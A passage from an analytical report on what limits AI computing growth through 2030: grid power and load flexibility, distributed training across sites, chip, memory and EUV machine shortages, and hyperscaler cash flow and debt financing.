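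Location is a bigger problem. Johnson and colleagues modeled 49 GW of new data centers where developers had announced them. The region that includes Virginia got about 13 GW, compared with less than 4 GW when the model assigned the sites. Data centers there would have their power reduced in more than 550 hours a year and lose about 2% of their energy. That would cost $200–260 million a year per gigawatt, about as much as a week's delay, so a developer might still accept it. But the model leaves out transmission lines within each region, and a separate EPRI study found that limits on these lines significantly reduce the room for new data centers.

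Johnson and colleagues call their estimates upper bounds, which is too strong because they also assumed that no region had spare reserves in 2024. Any region that had some could take more load than their model allows.

Companies are making larger claims. In September 2026, Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia launched an alliance for flexible data centers. The alliance says flexibility could fit about 100 GW onto the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues consider about half of that realistic, even with ideal siting. Parker (2026) called power "a defining constraint" on American AI infrastructure in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, published on the blog of Nvidia, which would sell more chips if utilities connected data centers sooner.

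Rules for data centers that can cut their power use are developing slowly. Google has agreed to reduce its use on request in Indiana and Tennessee. PJM proposed to let data centers avoid capacity charges if they accepted cuts in emergencies, but the industry objected because the plan would have forced some to take part if too few volunteered. Texas approved a clearer arrangement in June 2026. Under it, a 150 MW data center can connect at full size if it lets the grid operator cut its use to 100 MW when lines are full, until new lines are ready. Tim Profeta, one of the Duke researchers, told the Nicholas Institute (2026) in March that the next step was to show how flexibility could work in practice.

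### Training spread over several sites

Distributed training addresses the claim that no single place can supply enough power for a very large training run. Epoch AI designed a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber-optic network would link them.

When training is split among data centers, each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange and combine their results and update every copy. Epoch AI estimated that processing a batch would take about five seconds and exchanging the results would take a quarter of a second. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, a 100-day run would take only five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

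Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. But long links add points of failure and require permits in many states. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single campuses of up to a few gigawatts.

Distributed training lets a company use many small amounts of spare power, but it doesn't add to the supply. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when local demand peaks. A data center beside it would have to share the plant's output during those hours, so the plan also depends on the data center being able to cut its power use then. The plan might not shorten the wait for a grid connection either. Epoch AI reported that connection requests above 200 MW took more than 55 months, and all 23 sites would be larger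 than that.

### Whether the routes add up to 100 gigawatts

The table adjusts Epoch AI's figures to reflect what American data centers could use. The gas figure leaves out Mitsubishi and the makers of engines and fuel cells, so it is probably too low.

| Route | Headline figure | Dependable US capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Over 200 GW, worldwide | About 48 GW, all buyers |
| Solar with batteries | 200 GW of panels | About 40 GW, all buyers |
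| Load flexibility | 76–126 GW | About 50 GW |

If AI got half of the gas and solar capacity, the total would be about 94 GW, nearly enough for Epoch AI's aggressive case. But more than half of that total would come from load flexibility, the least proven route. Epoch AI worried that nobody could know how flexibility would work at close to 100 GW.

In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that the grid could not keep up. They estimated that the United States was adding only 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, rising to over 20 GW by 2030, and that other customers needed some of it. They calculated that the grid's spare capacity was close to zero and would be negative by 2027. In PJM's auction for 2027/28, reserves were 14.4% of demand, below the 20% target. They also described utilities that promised 500 MW for 2027 and later moved the date to 2029, often without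 paying a penalty.

Their supply estimate is close to Epoch AI's. Five years at 15 to 20 GW a year would add 75 to 100 GW, compared with 88 GW of gas and solar in the table. The disagreement is over demand. Epoch AI's aggressive case was 100 GW in total by 2030, while SemiAnalysis expected data centers of all kinds to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030 alone.

SemiAnalysis didn't expect power to stop that growth. It forecast that on-site plants would supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028, and asked in its title whether on-site power would exceed 40 GW by that year. It expected the market for on-site equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. This forecast requires much more new power than Epoch AI's. Even if the grid added 20 GW in 2030 and all of it went to data centers, on-site plants would still have to supply 64 GW in a single year. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore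 fairly safe if AI needs 100 GW by 2030, but if SemiAnalysis is right about demand, it depends on the new on-site power industry growing very quickly.

### A limit that developers can pay to avoid

If a company can pay more to get power without waiting for the grid, the grid is not the binding limit on its computing. A developer whose generators start before its chips arrive loses no computing, even if the utility connects the site three years late.

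Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $30 billion, including chips. Adding an on-site power plant for $2.6–6.0 billion would raise that cost by 9–20%, so a company with a fixed budget would have less to spend on chips and could build about 8–17% less capacity. The slow grid therefore somewhat reduces the computing such a company can build, but doesn't cap it. If a company can easily borrow more, the slow grid mainly reduces its profit.

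Power is still the main limit for developers in the months before their on-site plant starts, and for those that can't pay for one. It would become the main limit for everyone if equipment makers fell behind demand. There was little sign of this in June 2026, when SemiAnalysis reported that many more turbines were available for resale. Dylan Patel called chips the biggest bottleneck and said generating equipment has much simpler supply chains than chips do.

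### Permits and pollution

Bypassing the grid also shifts some of the burden to other people, which is why xAI's turbines in Mississippi and Oracle's plans in New Mexico met so much opposition. Dylan Patel acknowledged that air permits were a challenge but said the Trump administration had made them much easier to get and that developers could avoid a lot of red tape in Texas. Several developers were planning on-site plants of more than 5 GW there, although SemiAnalysis found only a few of the plans credible.

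Load flexibility can also increase pollution, because existing coal and gas plants have to run more. Johnson and colleagues estimated that serving the announced data centers in the region around Virginia without new plants would add about 70 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 10 million if developers chose sites with more spare grid capacity. The estimate excludes emissions from the data centers' own backup generators, some of which burn diesel.

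Other developers connect to power plants that already serve the public. Amazon plans a 1,200 MW data center beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas. Such a project can start without a new plant, but it leaves less electricity for everyone else. Texas regulators can therefore refuse it or require the data center to use less power in an emergency.

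## What chip, memory and financing data show

Faster power connections add computing only if there are enough chips to use the power. In Epoch AI's 2024 comparison, chip supply was less of a constraint than power, but chips became much harder to get in 2026.

### The chip forecast and the results through 2025

In August 2024 Epoch AI expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to set the pace for AI chips. New packaging plants need complex equipment from many suppliers, and memory makers had nearly sold out of HBM until 2026. Wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, seemed plentiful. The 2 million H100s that Nvidia might ship in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for 5-nanometer chips. (Names like "5-nanometer" refer to generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer.)

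| Input | Forecast in August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 33,000–35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, then growth of 60% a year | 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025 |
| HBM | Growth of 45–60% a year | Sales rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025 |
| Advanced wafers | Not the main limit | AI chips used about 12% in 2025 |
| AI chips | Growth of 30–100% a year | TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing rose about 66% in the year to September 2026 |

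The forecast was right about which inputs would be in short supply in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of the 3- to 5-nanometer wafers. Packaging capacity expanded faster than Epoch AI had expected.

The last row of the table is only a rough check on chip output, because high-performance computing includes ordinary processors and revenue rises with prices as well as volume. The growth rate also assumes that the category had the same share of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 as in the whole year, 58%. Its share was 68% in the third quarter of 2026 (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

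TSMC itself underestimated its 2026 revenue growth. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in January, chief executive C.C. Wei forecast growth of close to 30%. In July he expected slightly more than 40%. By October the forecast was 44%, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*.

### How 3-nanometer capacity ran short

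TSMC's 3-nanometer lines had mostly made processors for phones and PCs, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips used an older process. In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon began moving their main AI chips to 3-nanometer production, which AMD already used for some of its own. The processors and networking chips that work alongside these AI chips moved too.

In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis) estimated that AI would use just under 60% of 3-nanometer chip output that year and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI had said in 2024 that such a large share was plausible, but left that possibility out of its main forecast.

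This matters because AI chips had been growing mostly by taking capacity from other products. TSMC said in October 2026 that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid- to high-single-digit percentage each year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). AI chips could grow much faster while their share was small. If AI uses 12% of the wafers, taking another 12% from phone makers doubles its supply, but once it uses 86%, taking all the rest adds only 16%. Any further growth has to come from new factories.

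Dylan Patel estimated that new chip factories take two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for the fastest data centers. TSMC can't add more machines to its existing buildings because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where chips are made. It was also late to expand. According to Chiam and colleagues, its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. TSMC spent $40.9 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $60–64 billion in 2026.

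Most of that money will produce chips later. 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会* that TSMC's second Arizona factory would start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and that an extra 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, Taiwan, would follow in the first half of 2028. In the meantime, TSMC was converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer work and getting more wafers from its existing lines.

The phone industry could still give up some chipmaking capacity. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of its 3-nanometer wafers, or about 109,000, to AI in 2026 would produce about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the successors to Blackwell. Dylan Patel estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs 55,000 wafers, so the transfer would supply about 2 GW, but the additional chips would also need memory.

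### Why memory ran short too

A memory maker that switches a production line to HBM gives up about three bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM it gains, because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit. With HBM4, which arrived in 2026, the ratio approaches four. AI chips also need more memory with each generation. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell chips, and Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin.

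Memory makers were slow to respond. Many lost money in 2023, and Dylan Patel said they had built no new factories for three or four years. They started again only after prices rose, so he expected little new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. For a while, higher prices also gave manufacturers less reason to switch production to HBM, the memory used in AI chips, because ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts.

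Lower sales of phones and PCs would free some memory production capacity for HBM. According to Chiam and colleagues, a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free ordinary memory equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. Because HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, the same wafers would meet only about 27% of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expected a smaller fall in shipments, of 10–15%.

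AI chips can't easily use ordinary memory in place of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Dylan Patel calculated that a stack of HBM4 moves about 2.5 terabytes of data per second. Ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge would move 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, or 20 to 40 times less. The processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

Packaging, the main concern of 2024, was less of a problem. Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing, partly because TSMC could send work to outside packaging companies. TSMC also had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make.

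### Had silicon replaced power?

Chiam and colleagues concluded in March that the industry was "now firmly in the silicon shortage phase", after earlier shortages of packaging and data center power. They cited rising rental prices for AI processors and said that every neocloud they asked had already sold its capacity. This is weak evidence for their claim, because a power shortage would also make working processors scarce and expensive to rent.

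Google is a better example. Dylan Patel said Google had to install large numbers of Nvidia's processors because it couldn't get enough of its own chips, called TPUs, to fill its data centers. When Google asked for more wafers, TSMC reportedly offered only 5–10% more for 2026. Nvidia had ordered earlier, and some of its orders could not be canceled. Google therefore had data centers ready before it had enough TPUs, but it could still fill them with Nvidia's chips. The case shows a shortage of TPUs but doesn't show that data centers stood empty for lack of chips.

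Evidence from later in the year mostly supports the claim. In October TSMC said it had looked at its customers' finances, data center construction and power supply, and had sent a team to the United States to check on construction and power. It still expected demand to exceed what it could make, and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow.

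TSMC had a reason to reassure investors, since Asian chip stocks were falling sharply that day. But overestimating demand would leave it with expensive factories and too few orders. TSMC had checked whether its customers could power their chips and was still increasing investment, which is good evidence that power was not holding back most orders.

The evidence that power had stopped mattering is weaker. Chips can be scarce worldwide while power delays individual sites, such as the Stargate campus in New Mexico. TSMC also compared supply with the demand its customers reported, and those customers may already have reduced their plans because of power. SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of both chips and data centers, was still warning about the grid in June. On the evidence through autumn, chips and memory probably limited worldwide AI computing more than power did in 2026, though power was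 nearly as limiting in some places.

The main limit on AI growth could change again, from chips to power, if chip output grows faster than the power supply once the new chip and memory factories open in 2027 and 2028.

### The machines that print the chips

Dylan Patel expects chips to remain the limit, but he argued that by 2028 or 2029 the shortage will move from factory buildings to the machines inside them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use very short wavelengths of light to print the finest patterns on a wafer and cost $300–400 million each. ASML can make about 70 a year, and Patel expects that to rise to a little over 100 by the end of the decade.

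To convert machines into gigawatts, he started with the wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin systems. Besides 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, they need about 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. A 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times:

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine can process 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time:

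75 × 8,760 hours × 0.90 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines, which he rounded to 3.5

The 3.5 machines are not used up. They can produce chips for another gigawatt the next year, so the limit depends on all the machines in use and not only on new ones. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 in early 2026. Patel expected about 700 by the end of 2030:

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW of new AI chips a year

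The ceiling of 200 GW a year assumes that every EUV machine is used to make AI chips, although phones and PCs also need some of them. Even so, the ceiling is high. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of it. RAND's forecast of 327 GW worldwide in 2030 implies adding about 135 GW that year if capacity grows by 70%, which would require about 470 machines, or two-thirds of the total. EUV machines would therefore limit AI only if demand exceeds most of the published forecasts or a large share of the machines is still used for other products.

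The strongest part of the argument is that paying more can't quickly increase the supply of EUV machines. A gigawatt of AI data center costs about $50 billion by Patel's estimate, while the 3.5 EUV machines needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion, so buyers would pay much more for them. But each machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. Power equipment is easier to substitute, because a developer who can't buy a large turbine can try engines or fuel cells.

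Patel's figure is less certain than the mechanism behind it. He left out improvements in the machines' speed, though he said their capability had more than doubled over time. If the average machine in 2030 processed 30% more wafers per hour, the ceiling would be 260 GW. Memory makers also hope to build memory in three dimensions, which would give them many more bits per EUV pass, but probably not before the end of the decade. Older machines could make more 7-nanometer chips, but these would use more power for the same work and lose time sending data between chips.

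In July, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he did not foresee any bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans, because it works with equipment suppliers well in advance (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). But in October the company described equipment supply as still tight. Neither statement contradicts Patel, who thought factory space would be the main problem in 2026 and 2027.

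### What 30 GW of chips means

Chip sales give another way to estimate how much power AI needs. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold through the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they ran at full load at once. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to include servers, networking, cooling and losses in power distribution. For one H100:

700 W × 2.5 = 1,750 W

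The 30 GW total includes about 12 GW for the AI chips. Epoch AI multiplied the chips' power by 2.5 to get the total, a factor it took from a data center with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Its 2024 figure of 1,700 watts per H100 implies a factor of about 2.43, which would reduce the total to about 29 GW. The data cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2022, and the final quarter of 2025 is partly extrapolated.

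The 30 GW estimate is of the power the chips would need, not the power they were getting. It would be the same if 5 GW of those chips had been sitting in warehouses. In Dunnmon and colleagues' formula, the estimate is P_C and energized capacity is P_A.

The similar number in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast is the power that might be available for AI in the United States by 2030 if supply grew as utilities then expected. If half of the world's AI chips were in the United States at the end of 2025, the share EPRI assumed for 2030, they would have needed about 15 GW, already half of Epoch's 2030 figure. If that need grew by 50% a year, it would exceed 30 GW before the end of 2027. Either developers would have found much more power than utilities expected in 2024, or many chips would be idle.

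### How many idle chips the totals could hide

Electricity use can help check whether the chips were running. Gartner's 2026 forecast, with a share of cooling added, puts AI's electricity use in 2025 at 147 TWh, an average of about 17 GW. AI data centers use about 60–80% of their capacity on average, so this implies 21–28 GW of working capacity. Because the number of chips rose during the year, we can compare this range with a midpoint. EPRI and Epoch AI put AI capacity at about 10 GW at the start of 2025, and the midpoint between that and 30 GW is 20 GW. By this comparison, the chips were using at least as much electricity as expected.

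The result doesn't rule out a large number of idle chips, because the range for working capacity is 7 GW wide, enough to power about 4 million H100s. Gartner may also have estimated electricity use from server sales, in which case it would have counted servers in warehouses as running.

Some chips would be idle even without a power shortage. If capacity grew from 10 to 30 GW in 2025, manufacturers sold about 1.7 GW of chips each month. A two-month delay for shipping and installation would leave more than 3 GW of chips not yet running. That is about 1.9 million H100s, worth nearly $60 billion at Epoch AI's 2024 price of $30,000 each. Nadella could therefore have had many chips in storage even if the industry had no unusual surplus.

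The rough total of 44 GW from Epoch AI's site database can't settle the question either, because Epoch AI probably estimates the world's computing from chip sales. If so, the 44 GW figure partly reflects the sales data, and idle chips would make the known sites look like a smaller share of the world's computing.

The same problem affects estimates for individual companies. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed data center power into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Dylan Patel put OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at roughly 2 GW. Together, the two figures imply about 850,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, which is plausible for a mix of old and new chips. But Epoch's conversion assumes that chips fill the available power, so it can't show whether OpenAI had more chips waiting for power.

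The totals therefore don't rule out several million idle chips, but a surplus that large is unlikely. Companies with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips they couldn't use probably wouldn't have kept asking TSMC for more throughout 2026.

### Spending more than the business brings in

Money could limit AI growth before power or chips do. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash flow by 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

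That happened roughly on schedule. 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the quarter to September.

| Company | When trends put spending above cash flow | Free cash flow, quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
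| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | $18.6 billion |

Together the four companies spent about $26 billion more than their businesses brought in. Oracle was already doing so by June. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and Alphabet's figure also included a $5.2 billion European Union fine and extra stocks of TPUs for sale to other companies. But Alphabet and Meta both began spending more than they brought in earlier than the trends suggested.

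*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to invest $720–740 billion over the full year, up from about $640 billion in January. The planned total for the year had slipped slightly since July, but only because Microsoft expected late deliveries from outside suppliers.

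At $30–50 billion per gigawatt, the year's spending would pay for roughly 15–24 GW. Some of that money goes to ordinary computing and to deposits on turbines and buildings for later years, so the new AI capacity should be smaller. The chip shortage also affects the price per gigawatt. If expensive memory raised the price from $40 billion to $50 billion, the same budget would buy 20% less capacity.

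### Whether lenders will fill the gap

Negative cash flow limits growth only if companies can't raise money elsewhere. Alphabet had recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia had sold bonds, according to The Decoder.

AI developers have much less cash than these companies, so their ability to borrow is a harder test. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how investors financed data centers for Anthropic. In November 2025, with annualized revenue under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly that much debt connected with the plan.

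About $34.5 billion of the financing was for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which benefits from sales of the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest protected part but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without that promise. Another $15.2 billion was for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power, and Google guaranteed part of the rent.

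Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier AI. The case supports that conclusion for a developer backed by powerful suppliers, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry because most of the lenders relied on Broadcom or Google as well as Anthropic. Lenders committed the money before the autumn sell-off, and Google's parent has since reported negative cash flow.

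The Information described capital, rather than computing, as the main bottleneck, in an article introducing a panel of executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies have no large older business to pay for their data centers, so borrowing costs could halt their construction long before Microsoft's. Their financing problems could also slow the larger companies that rent computing from them.

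### The autumn fall in AI shares

Investors became more worried in October 2026. On 15 October chip stocks including Samsung, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron fell sharply amid concerns about interest rates, returns on AI spending and calls to slow AI development. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) described investors as increasingly wary of data center spending after Meta's shares fell. On 29 October Alphabet's shares dropped more than 12%, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year, so weak demand for its computing was not an obvious cause.

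Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and can make lenders more cautious, but they don't immediately stop projects that already have financing. After the October reports, Amazon still expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027. TSMC kept its investment plan unchanged.

At the end of October, TSMC still had more orders than it could fill, which suggests that money was not yet the limit on AI growth. If it were, there would be chips and powered buildings that nobody could afford. Financing could become the limit in 2027 or 2028, when new factories ease the chip shortage and companies have to pay for the extra output. S&P Global Ratings expected six of the largest AI investors, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. If lenders are unwilling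 to wait that long, AI capacity could grow more slowly even where power is available.
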